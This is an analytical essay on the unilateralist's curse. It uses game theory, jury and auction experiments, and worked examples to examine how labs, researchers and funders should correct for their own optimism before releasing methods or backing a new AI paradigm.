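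If publication would be bad, each scientist has a 25 per cent chance of getting a misleading signal and publishes on it about 15 per cent of the time. Each therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one of the fifteen does so is 43 per cent. If publication would be good, each has about an 11 per cent chance of publishing, and the chance that nobody does is 18 per cent. The table compares these error rates with those of the naive rule and of a rule that lets one scientist, chosen in advance, decide for everyone.

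| Rule, with fifteen actors | Wrong action in bad cases | Wrong inaction in good cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 99% | almost 0% | 49% |
| Equilibrium | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One designated actor | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Fifteen scientists following the naive rule do barely better than a coin toss. Rational ones do much better. As the group grows, their chance of wrongly publishing levels off at about 42 per cent instead of approaching certainty, and their chance of wrongly withholding levels off at about 19 per cent. Their average error is still always higher than it would be if fourteen of the fifteen left the decision to the other one. The essay therefore suggests that Bostrom and colleagues may be too optimistic in saying that sufficient rationality lifts the curse.

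These limits depend heavily on how accurate the signals are and how the actors weigh the two mistakes. If wrongly publishing were a little more than twice as bad as wrongly staying silent, a very large group would publish in only about 12 per cent of bad cases, but it would also stay silent in about 69 per cent of good ones.

The theory behind the essay comes from work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring a unanimous verdict, which is commonly believed to protect innocent defendants, can lead to high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. The chance of convicting an innocent person may even rise with the size of the jury. When conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may infer that the others have seen stronger evidence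 of guilt, and vote to convict too. In the publication game, silence corresponds to conviction because it also requires everyone's agreement.

Equilibrium behaviour is also fragile. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that when actors have identical aims and equal access to evidence but cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is an equilibrium. But if the strategy involves acting with some probability, any one actor can change that probability without making the expected result worse. In the game with fifteen scientists, one of them could go back to publishing on every favourable signal. Wrong action would rise to 55 per cent and wrong inaction would fall to 5 per cent, leaving the average error at 30 per cent. If three did so, the average would rise to about 37 per cent, and if all fifteen did, to 49 per cent.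 No single scientist therefore has much reason to keep to the shared strategy, although the group needs most of them to.

Armstrong also thinks a group could plausibly do better by giving its members different roles, and the designated actor's result in the table supports this. Still, the five labs with thresholds did better than a single lab deciding alone, because they could tell strong estimates from weak ones and act only on the strong ones. The scientists' favourable signals are all equally strong, so the scientists can reduce bad publications only by ignoring some of their evidence at random. How much an actor can achieve through private reasoning therefore depends on whether it knows how strong its own evidence is.

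People sometimes reason this way, but not always. In a jury experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many subjects voted against their own signal, roughly as the theory predicts. Buyers did less well in a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which a buyer made an offer that a seller could accept or refuse. Offers in one version averaged 3.78, whereas a fully rational buyer would have offered about 3, according to figures reproduced in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026).

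### Letting one actor decide

Few people can be relied on to do the mathematics, so Bostrom and colleagues also consider simple norms that don't require actors to change their beliefs. They call this approach moral deference, and their slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought". The fifth lab may still believe that release would be good and that the other four are mistaken, as long as it follows the norm.

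A person can accept such a norm under many moral theories. A rule consequentialist, who thinks an act is right if the rules with the best overall consequences permit it, could treat the norm as a genuine moral principle. Others could treat it as a guide to doing what they already have reason to do. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz holds that people should normally obey an authority if they are more likely to act on the reasons that apply to them by obeying than by judging for themselves.

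In their simplest example, the tallest person able to undertake the initiative decides for the group. That person acts if their own estimate is positive, and nobody else acts. This works in the model even though height has nothing to do with good judgement. If the actors are unbiased on average, so is the tallest, and the others' optimism no longer affects the outcome. The labs could equally choose whichever of them comes first alphabetically. The group would then make each kind of mistake as often as a single lab does, which is 16 per cent of the time in the examples above.

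The rule offers no protection if the chosen actor is biased or incompetent. In the earlier example of four labs with a spread of 0.5 and one with a spread of 2, giving the decision to one of the careful labs would produce a wrong release 2 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the careless one. The labs could try to choose the best judge among them, but they would have to agree on who that was, and each might rate itself highly.

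Everyone must also know who is in the group. If the tallest person has never heard of the initiative, nobody undertakes it, however good it is. If a sixth lab that the others have overlooked follows its own estimate, two labs are deciding instead of one, and the chance of a wrong release rises to 29 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues think the tallest-decides norm is very unlikely to gain wide acceptance. It is useful mainly because it shows that a group can lift the curse without any member revising an estimate.

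### Deferring to laws and customs

A more realistic norm is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, whenever universal deference to them would lift the curse. Many laws would lift it by requiring a democratic decision or by giving one body authority over an area. Obeying a law that lets every lab publish what it likes does not satisfy the norm, because such a law does nothing to lift the curse.

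Informal customs can also work. In 2003, after two studies that some thought might help people develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice about publishing them. The procedures had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think compliance with them may have helped to lift the curse. An author or editor can follow such a procedure without understanding the curse. Because the norm reinforces rules that people already support, it may win acceptance more easily than a new one.

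In his 2016 reply, Armstrong argues that institutions already keep the problem under control in many areas. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to spray sulphates into the atmosphere over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries usually settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, in which they share information and compare estimates of the benefits. He also notes that societies often benefit from individual errors. Most entrepreneurs with an idea that everybody else thinks worthless are probably wrong, but an economy benefits when many of them try. The curse may therefore give each entrepreneur a good reason to doubt their idea without being an argument against entrepreneurship.

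This defence works best where mistakes are survivable and common enough that institutions have adapted to them. Armstrong's counterexample is gain-of-function research on flu viruses, which deliberately gives a virus new abilities. When critics warned that a virus might escape or be used in an attack, researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities, and general arguments about the value of knowledge. Science had developed these tools for ordinary research problems, and Armstrong sees no reason to think they were suited to a small chance of an enormous disaster.

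Armstrong thinks companies have to take on the responsibility themselves where regulators are corrupt, badly managed or under an industry's influence. New technologies pose a related difficulty because regulators seldom prepare for them in advance. In 2016, he named future AI, rather than the systems of the time, as a case that combined weak regulation, extreme risks and new technology. By his reasoning, a lab in that position could not assume that an institution would catch its mistakes and would have to correct for the curse itself.

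Deference to national law can also move the problem from labs to countries. Suppose five countries each have a regulator whose judgement is as good as one lab's, and every lab obeys its own country's regulator. The chance that at least one regulator permits a method with a true value of −1 is 58 per cent, as it was when the labs decided for themselves. Once a lab in the permissive country publishes, the method is available everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues note that many areas have no relevant international law, so that the nation with the most favourable view would in effect decide for the others.

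They also admit that the norm may sometimes require people to defer to biased procedures or officials. An institution that rejects almost every initiative would remove the curse but create the opposite error, and in some well-known historical cases people did good by defying one. The norm guards against this a little, because it requires deference only where deference would lift the curse, not merely reduce the number of initiatives. But someone already convinced that an institution is wrong can easily conclude that it is also biased.

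### Imagining a vote

Bostrom and colleagues also propose a norm for actors who have no suitable institution and cannot hold a real vote. Each actor should undertake the initiative only if it judges that a majority of those able to do so would vote in favour. If all the actors predicted one another's views correctly, the result would match that of a real vote, and the group's bias towards action would disappear.

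Actors may well predict others' views badly, since people tend to assume that others agree with them. Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help somewhat even then, by restraining the actors with the most favourable estimates, as long as those actors realise that they are more optimistic than most.

The imagined vote corrects the curse only when an actor has separate evidence about its peers, such as what they have said about similar methods or its own history of being more hopeful than they are. Suppose the fifth lab has an estimate of +0.3 and no information about the other four. On the assumptions used for the thresholds, it should think that the true value is probably positive and that each of the others is therefore about 55 per cent likely to have a positive estimate too. It would then predict a majority in favour and release the method. Any lab with a positive estimate would reason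 the same way, so sensible labs with no knowledge of one another would end up following the naive rule.

The peers' inaction can be evidence of this kind, but it is easy to misread. Four labs that have had the method for a year without releasing it may have judged it harmful, may not have considered releasing it, or may be waiting for each other. If all five labs privately favour release but each takes the others' silence as disapproval, they will all withhold a method that they would have approved unanimously in a vote. The supposition behind the optimal threshold is less exposed to this problem, because an actor using the threshold only has to know what rule the others are following, not guess why they are silent.

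It is also unclear whom to include in the imagined vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe three actors who could undertake an initiative, two of whom favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve it. Counting only those able to act can also distort the result by excluding people who never developed the means because they judged the initiative harmful. If a dozen labs had considered the new method and seven had abandoned the work as too dangerous, a poll of the remaining five would leave out the strongest opponents.

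Including outsiders raises a separate problem when the decision is whether to release information. Outsiders cannot judge whether to publish a way of making HIV airborne without knowing what the publication would contain, and telling them would already release it. In a note, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a solution that works only for an imagined vote. The experts could imagine that the outsiders already knew the secret, and ask whether most of them would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it.

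## Whether people make the correction

Actors can correct for much of the curse by reasoning about it or following a simple norm, but this helps only if they do it. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with 847 more, on how people behave when any one of them can make a risky event happen. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios in some experiments, and laypeople played economic games in others. As in Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would further it. The motivating example was a single team that synthesised horsepox virus and published the work, although other researchers might have refrained.

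Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often acted when their own information made action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking steps that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often.

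### A game with two boxes

In one of the games, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses to impose box B on everyone. Before deciding, each player receives a hint that points to one of the boxes and is told the hint's strength, which is the probability that it is correct and ranges from 51 to 100 per cent. Players do not see one another's hints.

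Someone playing alone should open box B on any hint that favours it. In a group, each player should require a stronger hint as the number of players grows, by the same reasoning as for the action thresholds.

People barely made this adjustment, according to *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of the game for a 2025 Santa Fe Institute course. Baldava approximated the data from Lewis and colleagues with a simple formula. As the group grows from three to fifty, the confidence the average player requires rises from about 76 per cent to 77 per cent under this formula, while the simulation's equilibrium level rises from about 75 per cent to about 97 per cent. The table uses the equilibrium solved directly from the game's rules, which is nearly the same.

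The table also shows how these thresholds would affect the group. "Wrong imposition" is the chance that somebody imposes box B when the prize is in box A, and "missed prize" is the chance that the group opens the wrong box, whether that is A or B. The columns for people are rough because they use Baldava's approximation.

| Players | Confidence required, people | Confidence required, equilibrium | Wrong imposition, people | Wrong imposition, equilibrium | Missed prize, people | Missed prize, equilibrium |
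|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 21% | 19% | 21% | 18% |
| 5 | 76% | 82% | 32% | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 54% | 12% | 27% | 11% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 97% | 6% | 49% | 4% |

A player deciding alone would miss the prize about 25 per cent of the time. Groups of three and five do better, but a group of ten does slightly worse, and a group of fifty does about as well as a coin toss. If the players adjusted properly, each increase in size would help, because somebody in a large group will probably have a very strong hint.

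People in the game were more careful than the naive rule would make them. Under that rule, a player would choose box B on any hint in its favour, and a group of three would wrongly impose it 58 per cent of the time. But people were about equally careful whatever the size of the group. Their average threshold happened to be close to the right one for three players, so groups of three looked almost rational, but it was far too low for ten.

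People also vary widely around this average. In Baldava's approximation, individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points, so about one player in eight would impose box B with less than 60 per cent confidence. These players cause a disproportionate share of the harm. If all ten members of a group required exactly 76 per cent, they would wrongly impose box B about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when their thresholds vary. In the standard model of the curse, only the actors' estimates differ. In practice their caution differs too, and the least cautious player is the most likely to act.

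### Reluctance to be responsible

The reluctance that Lewis and colleagues call responsibility aversion reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The box game suggests why both conditions matter. In Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from one cent to one dollar adds 4.4 percentage points to the confidence players require. For three players, this brings the average threshold to about 80 per cent, above the equilibrium of 74, and cuts the chance of wrongly imposing box B from 21 to about 16 per cent.

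In a group of fifty, the same increase takes the average threshold from 77 to 81 per cent, when it should be 97, and reduces the chance of a wrong imposition only from 97 to about 93 per cent. A roughly fixed amount of extra caution can be enough for a small group but is much too little for a large one. People in a large group may also feel less responsible if they think somebody else would have acted anyway.

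Responsibility aversion is a poor substitute for the correction even in small groups. The best threshold in the box game depends only on the probabilities, so a larger prize should not change it. When three players become more cautious because of the dollar, they also leave box B closed more often when it holds the prize, 28 per cent of the time instead of 21. They no longer act too often, but they are now too cautious, and overall they miss the prize slightly more often than before.

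Other work suggests that this restraint might weaken when people can share the blame. In the experiments in *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023), players regretted a poor choice less when they could blame another player for failing to make a better move. Reuben and co-authors found that people who could send dishonest or unfavourable messages felt less guilty and thought antisocial behaviour more acceptable when they had a partner, but only if the partner took an active part in the decision.

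If these findings carry over to technology decisions, people could feel less restraint when they decide as a group. A scientist who alone releases a dangerous method can expect to carry the blame alone. Members of a company board who approve the same release together might feel the blame less, even if they care as much about the outcome as the scientist does. To other companies, the board is still a single actor. This is a guess from quite different experiments, but it gives some reason to doubt that responsibility aversion would protect the public as well in large organisations as it does in small games.

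### Neglecting what others' choices imply

Research on auctions and bargaining suggests that people often understand what others are likely to do but don't work out what they can learn from those choices. Economists call this reasoning "cursed", after the winner's curse. It would be a more specific explanation for why people act too readily than greed, overconfidence or a fondness for acting.

*Cursed Rationalizability* gives an example that resembles the fifth lab's problem. A player must decide whether to enter a venture when conditions have a three-quarters chance of being good. A better-informed player will enter only if they are good. Entering together earns 1, while entering alone would lose 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. The uninformed player can end up alone only in bad conditions, so the expected value of entering is ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −½, and the player should stay out.

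A cursed player also knows that the other will be absent a quarter of the time, but treats the absence as unrelated to conditions. Because conditions are usually good, the player expects to lose only 2 on average when alone. Entering therefore seems to be worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2, or +¼, so the cursed player enters. Similarly, the fifth lab might correctly predict that no other lab will release the method, but fail to treat their reluctance as evidence about it.

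Holt and Sherman's 1994 bidding experiment is a good test because it included a version in which the same mistake should make people too cautious. A buyer makes one offer for a company that is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. Only the seller knows the company's value, and a computer playing the seller accepts any offer at least as high as its value to the seller. In one version, that value is between 1.50 and 6.00. A buyer who ignores what acceptance implies about the company's value would offer 3.56, more than the best offer of 3.00, because they expect to get an average company, worth about 5.63 to them. But an offer of 3.56 buys only companies worth that much or less to the seller, which are worth about 3.80 to the buyer on average.

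In a second version, the value to the seller lies between 0.50 and 1.00. The best offer is 1.00, which always succeeds, but a cursed buyer offers 0.81. This buyer sees that a higher offer is more likely to be accepted but overlooks that the sellers it attracts have better companies. In a third version, cursed and rational buyers would both offer 2.00.

The re-analysis in *Cursed Rationalizability* shows that the real buyers offered too much in some cases and too little in others. They offered even more than the cursed prediction when failing to draw inferences from other people's decisions should make offers too high, even less when it should make them too low, and about the right amount when it should make no difference. The pattern fits this failure, whereas greed or general optimism would not easily explain the low offers. The same failure could lead labs to release too many methods and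 also to veto too many good safety standards.

People make the mistake even when no one else is involved. Charness and Levin replaced the seller with a card that the bidder turned over, and bidders still offered too much. Most of the overbidding disappeared when the experimenters presented a simplified version as an explicit choice between lotteries. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in reasoning about a condition that has not yet happened, such as "suppose my offer is accepted". In another recent experiment, people bid against computers that copied the bidders' own past bids, and the results are evidence against the idea that false beliefs about opponents cause the mistake.

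*Cursed Rationalizability* also suggests that people may reason better about events they have observed than about hypothetical ones. If so, a lab that learns that four others have rejected a method would be more likely to reconsider than one that has to imagine them rejecting it. It might also help to present the decision so that managers start from the other labs' rejection of the method instead of treating it as an afterthought. The experiments on bidding make this plausible, though managers are not choosing between simple lotteries.

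### Juries

Jury experiments are more encouraging, since people in them do sometimes reason about what others' decisions imply. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* had groups of three or six choose between options that stood for conviction and acquittal, under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict despite private evidence of innocence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts.

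The juries' verdicts fit the theory less well than the individual jurors' votes did. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), a working paper on the experiments, found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The paper accounts for both the votes and the verdicts with a model in which people respond to the incentives but make errors.

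Errors matter a great deal under unanimity because a single vote to acquit blocks conviction. Five jurors may infer that the others have strong evidence of guilt, but the sixth can still force an acquittal by voting on a private impression of innocence. In a unilateralist situation, publishing is like the vote to acquit because it takes only one actor. A group could therefore publish too often even if most of its members reasoned well. For the same reason, good average reasoning among AI labs would be only modestly reassuring.

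It is also unclear how many jurors who vote against their own evidence are making the inference. Davenport and Winet, in *Pivotal voting*, found that people often vote merely to help their group reach a decision, and suggest that this helps explain why jurors convict defendants they believe innocent. When the verdict must be unanimous, such a juror might vote to convict just to finish the trial. That motive would do little to restrain a lab, because staying silent does not settle whether the method is released when any other lab can still release it.

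*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later experiment with larger juries than earlier studies, is consistent with other findings that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Participants in most laboratory games are also told how accurate their evidence is, unlike real jurors. Li and Suzuki (2015) left out that information in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* and found that people could still vote strategically. People may therefore be able to make a rough correction without knowing the probabilities, but this does not show that they can judge how large it should be.

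### What experience teaches

Oil companies seem to have learned to allow for the winner's curse. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied American government auctions of offshore drilling leases between 1954 and 1970. Each company had paid for its own uncertain evidence about how much oil and gas a tract held. The economists compared the bids with the tracts' later value and found that bidders were aware of the curse and bid in a way largely consistent with equilibrium.

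This result is much more relevant to large organisations than a game for a dollar, because the companies were bidding real money, employed experts and had strong reasons to get the answer right. Hendricks and colleagues also found that a model in which a tract was worth much the same to every bidder fitted the data better than one in which each bidder had its own private value. A rival's low estimate is informative because the value is shared, and the unilateralist's curse depends on a similar assumption. The auctions all took place before the three Atlantic Richfield engineers published their account of the winner's curse in 1971, so companies could evidently allow for the problem before it was named.

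But an oil company that overpaid for a tract would eventually find out by drilling it. The company bore the loss itself and could use that experience in the next auction. A lab that wrongly releases a new training method may never find out, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the release, and a lab that wrongly withholds one learns even less. The harm from a release may also come years later and fall mostly on other people.

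Experience in one setting does not always transfer to another. In a laboratory study described in *Cursed Rationalizability*, construction managers who had bid for real contracts fell for the winner's curse as badly as students did. In their trade, they may have relied on rules of thumb that they did not apply to an unfamiliar game. The experimenters concluded that the curse was likely to be strongest in new markets and among people who took part too rarely to learn. A company that has released many ordinary AI models could be in the managers' position when it first considers releasing a new paradigm.

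Practice within a single game helps, but slowly. In an auction experiment by Avery and Kagel, two bidders each saw one of two numbers between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth their sum. The rational bid was twice one's own number. A bidder who ignored what winning implied would instead add 2.5, the average of the other number, to their own. Inexperienced bidders who saw a 1 bid 3.77 on average, slightly above the 3.5 this mistake would produce. Experienced bidders averaged 3.33, still much closer to 3.5 than to the rational bid of 2. In the wider literature on auctions, the winner's curse persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among bidders with a great deal of practice.

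These studies are fairly good evidence that expertise and good intentions do not automatically lead people to make the correction. Lewis and colleagues' scenarios are useful because the respondents included professionals who might face related decisions, such as AI researchers. People answering a scenario can also be taken to share the goal it describes, which is hard to ensure when studying real companies. But respondents risk nothing by answering, and they are not influenced by months of deliberation, advisers or investors.

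The stakes in the box game are real but very small. It is hard to extrapolate from the difference between a cent and a dollar to a decision that could affect millions of people. The head of a lab might be much more afraid of causing a disaster than a player is of losing a dollar. They might also have spent years on the method and stand to gain money and reputation from its success. These pressures work against each other, and the experiments cannot show which would be stronger.

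The head of a lab also has to judge how strong the lab's evidence is, whereas players in the game are told exactly. The right rule for five players is to wait until they are 82 per cent confident, but this would not protect five labs whose leaders felt 90 per cent sure on evidence that justified only 70 per cent.

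## Advancing an AI paradigm judged safer

Confidence is hardest to calibrate when a judgement combines several guesses, as a decision to advance a new AI paradigm always does. The value of advancing a paradigm is how much better the outcome is than it would have been otherwise, so a lab can be right that a paradigm is safe and still be wrong to promote it. If another group would have published the same method a year later, the lab only makes it available a year earlier, and both the benefits and the harms of doing so are smaller than they look.

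The estimate has four parts: how much easier the paradigm would make alignment, how likely developers are to adopt it, how much capability spillover it would cause, and how much it would speed up AI development in general. In simplified form,

value = a × s − c − t

where s is the safety gained if developers adopt the paradigm, a is the chance that they do, c is the harm from spillover, and t is the harm from faster development. If the push would slow development down, t is negative.

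If the true figures are s = 10, a = 20 per cent, c = 1.5 and t = 1.5, the push has a value of −1. A lab that has t right but estimates s at 12, a at 30 per cent and c at 1 will calculate a value of +1.1. None of the three estimates is unreasonable, but all three err in favour of the push, and the errors in s and a compound because those two figures are multiplied together.

### Four uncertain guesses

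Developers have little evidence about how easy a system is to align until somebody builds it. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers now align a model with human values only after its core capabilities exist, which leaves it easy to misalign. The paper proposes "model raising", in which alignment is part of the model's development from the start. The most convincing test would be to raise a leading model this way, but doing so would already advance the paradigm considerably. Developers can run small trials first, though a method that works on a small model may fail on a much more capable one.

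Capability spillover is easy to underestimate because nobody intends it. The essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that their work helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety. This is one writer's reading of the history, but if it is even roughly right, well-meaning people have underestimated spillover before. Spillover also differs between kinds of safety work. An Oxford paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compares four areas of research partly by how far cooperation in each would advance capabilities. It is therefore hard to estimate c just from knowing that a project is called safety research.

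Some people want researchers to hold such work back. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance* collects several of these appeals, including one from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who calls pushing the frontier of capabilities in the current paradigm "highly anti-social". His request is for people who do this for its own sake, and he exempts those whose alignment research does it as a side effect they regret. The fifth lab could easily conclude that the request does not apply to it, since it is working on a different paradigm and regrets any spillover it expects.

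Whether labs adopt a safer paradigm depends on other people's incentives. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where P(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe, suggests that financial pressure may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. Investors may also prefer labs that spend more on computing power and less on safety. If only the careful labs switched to a safer but weaker paradigm, they might fall behind the careless ones, and the gain in safety would be smaller than the number of adopters suggests.

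Even the sign of t is open to dispute. Two labs could agree that a push would bring powerful systems forward by a year and still disagree about whether that was bad. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an argument made by its opponents that alignment research advances mainly when AI does, because more capable systems give researchers better material to study and may eventually do some of the research. On this view, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, so a faster pace does less harm than it seems.

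The four guesses should also be consistent with each other. Developers tend to switch to methods that work well, and those methods usually make systems more powerful, so a lab that expects wide adoption should normally expect a lot of spillover. A lab that expects wide adoption but little spillover needs a special reason, such as a law that would require developers to use the paradigm.

### The errors that put one lab in front

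When labs follow the naive rule, the lab with the highest total acts, and a total is usually highest because several of its parts are too favourable. Suppose five labs disagree only about ease of alignment and spillover, and their errors on the two are independent and equally large. The most optimistic lab will overrate the ease of alignment five times in six and underrate spillover just as often. It will make both mistakes about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a lab picked at random.

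If all four parts are equally uncertain and simply add up, the pattern is weaker but still clear. The leading lab overrates any given part nearly three-quarters of the time, instead of half.

Most of the leading lab's overestimate comes from the part of the assessment that labs know least about. If errors about ease of alignment are typically twice as large as errors about spillover, they account on average for four-fifths of the overestimate, because each part's share is proportional to the variance of its errors. A lab that finds itself alone in favour should therefore start by doubting the part it has been least able to test. For a new paradigm, that is probably the claim that it is easier to align, which is also the lab's main reason for acting.

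This reasoning applies when a lab is first because it is the most optimistic. If a lab is first because it works faster or found the method earlier, being first is much weaker evidence of error.

### What a researcher, a funder and a lab can do alone

A researcher can publish a method, a funder can pay for a field of research that would not otherwise exist, and a lab can demonstrate that a paradigm works and then scale it up by training much larger systems. The model of the curse fits some of these steps better than others.

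| Step | Who else could take it | Whether one act is enough | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes a working recipe | Anyone who has found the method, including people the researcher has never heard of | Yes | No |
| A funder pays for a field | The few with enough money | Only if good researchers join and the work succeeds | In part, since the funder can stop paying but the results remain known |
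| A lab demonstrates and scales a paradigm | The few with enough staff and computing power | Enough to show that it works, but not to make the industry safer | In part, since the lab can shut down the system but rivals still know that it worked |

The model of the unilateralist's curse best fits the release of a working recipe. Several people within one lab may each be able to post the recipe, so there can be more actors than labs. The model fits less well when a paper only proposes a paradigm, as the one on model raising does, because somebody else still has to make the idea work. Most such proposals probably never lead to a working method, which limits both the good and the harm they do.

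A funder usually has fewer peers than a researcher and more chances to change its mind. It can pay for a small pilot, look at the results and then decide whether to continue. But a field gradually becomes less dependent on its first funder. The people trained in it will want to keep working, and if that funder leaves, some may take their skills to whichever company pays best.

A lab's demonstration is less reversible than it appears because, even if the lab publishes no details, rivals learn that the approach works and is worth funding. Scaling up, however, takes many separate decisions over months or years, and the lab can stop at any of them.

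The need for adoption offers some protection against the curse because it acts as a vote that nobody has to organise. Suppose that five labs each decide on their own estimate, and that a paradigm with a true value of −1 does harm only if the lab promoting it persuades at least two others to switch. At least three labs must then mistakenly judge the paradigm beneficial, which happens about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when one lab is enough. A paradigm with a true value of +1 would still win enough support about 97 per cent of the time.

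This protection covers only the harm that comes from adoption. Spillover can happen without anyone's agreement, because a rival can copy only the parts that make its systems stronger. The benefits of an expensive programme may therefore depend on several other labs adopting the paradigm, while one careless lab could cause much of the harm. Labs may also adopt a paradigm because it is profitable, so adoption by five labs does not necessarily mean that all five judged it safer.

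### Five labs and one favourable estimate

Suppose the fifth lab has a working recipe and now estimates the value of release at +1 instead of +0.3. Under the assumptions of the worked example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lab with no peers should halve this estimate to +0.5.

Suppose that four equally well-informed labs have each judged the method and declined to release it, using the naive rule. The fifth lab has to weight each possible true value by the chance that all four would have had negative estimates if that value were correct. A method worth +0.5 would get four negative estimates less than 1 per cent of the time, while a method worth −0.5 would get them about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging over all possible values gives an expectation of about −0.54, so the fifth lab should not release the method, although its own evidence was clearly favourable.

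| What the other labs' inaction means | Expected value of release |
|---|---|
| None of the four has looked at the method | +0.50 |
| One informed lab declined | +0.06 |
| Two informed labs declined | −0.21 |
| Three informed labs declined | −0.40 |
| Four informed labs declined | −0.54 |
| Each of the four had an even chance of having looked | +0.05 |
| Four informed labs declined, but all five labs share half the variance of their errors | −0.25 |

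A single informed refusal removes nearly all of the expected benefit. After four refusals, the fifth lab would need an estimate of about +3.3 to justify release, and only about one estimate in a hundred is that high under these assumptions. If the four labs had used the threshold of 1.13 instead of the naive rule, their refusals would be weaker evidence, but the fifth lab still should not release, because its estimate of +1 is just below that threshold.

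A lab with better evidence than its peers has a stronger case for going ahead. If its errors were typically half as large as theirs, its estimate of +1 would still be about +0.1 after adjusting for four refusals. The fifth lab's errors could be that much smaller if it had run experiments that the others had only imagined. But most labs probably think they understand their own method better than outsiders do, so the lab should be able to say what it knows that the others don't.

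Why the others did not act matters as much as how many of them there are. If they never examined the method, their inaction is no evidence about it, and the expected value of release stays at +0.5. Even a 50% chance that each of them examined it reduces that value to almost zero.

Commercial reasons are harder to interpret. Four labs might ignore a paradigm because they have already spent heavily on the current one. Their refusal would then strongly suggest that they would not adopt the paradigm, but it would not be evidence about whether the paradigm is safe. A fifth lab that learned this should lower a in the earlier formula and leave s unchanged. A lab might also keep a method secret because it wants to use the method itself. That suggests the method makes systems more powerful and that c is higher than the fifth lab thought.

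The fifth lab might therefore learn more by asking the others why they held back than by refining its own estimate. Whether the other four never looked at the method or looked and declined makes a difference of more than 1 on this scale, as large as a typical error in a lab's own judgement. Asking does little harm if the others already know about the method, but otherwise it may reveal part of what the lab is deciding whether to release.

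### Choosing the best of many paradigms

A funder can overrate a paradigm even if it is the only funder. It typically compares many paradigms and backs the one that looks best, which is likely to be one it has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. The unilateralist's curse differs in that it arises when many actors judge the same initiative.

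The disappointment grows with the number of options. According to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, someone choosing among three equally good options will overrate the winner by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and someone choosing among thirty will overrate it by about 2.

The problem is smaller when the options' true values differ more. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers a choice among three options. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option is 73 per cent. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

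The optimizer's curse can lead a funder to overestimate the paradigm it picks, but it may still have picked the right one. If the funder has to spend its money on one of three paradigms, and its estimates are equally reliable, the one with the highest estimate is the best choice. The overestimate does harm when the funder could also back none of them, because it can make a harmful paradigm look worth supporting.

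The two curses compound when several funders each search through several paradigms. Suppose there are six paradigms, each with a true value of −1, and all errors are independent.

| Funders | Paradigms each one considers | Chance that at least one harmful paradigm looks worth backing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 58% |
| 1 | 6 | 65% |
| 5 | 6 | 99% |

If five funders each assess six paradigms, they make thirty estimates, and the highest of thirty errors averages about 2. The example is bleak because every paradigm in it is harmful. If one of the six were much better than the rest, most funders would notice, and it would be more likely to get the money.

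Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, meaning a judgement made beforehand about how good such options usually are. Under the assumptions used for the five labs, this means halving the estimate. If the prior is right, a funder with an estimate of +1 should expect +0.5 whether it has considered one paradigm or sixty. Halving does not account for what other funders have concluded, so the funder also needs the second correction, which lowers the figure from +0.5 to −0.54.

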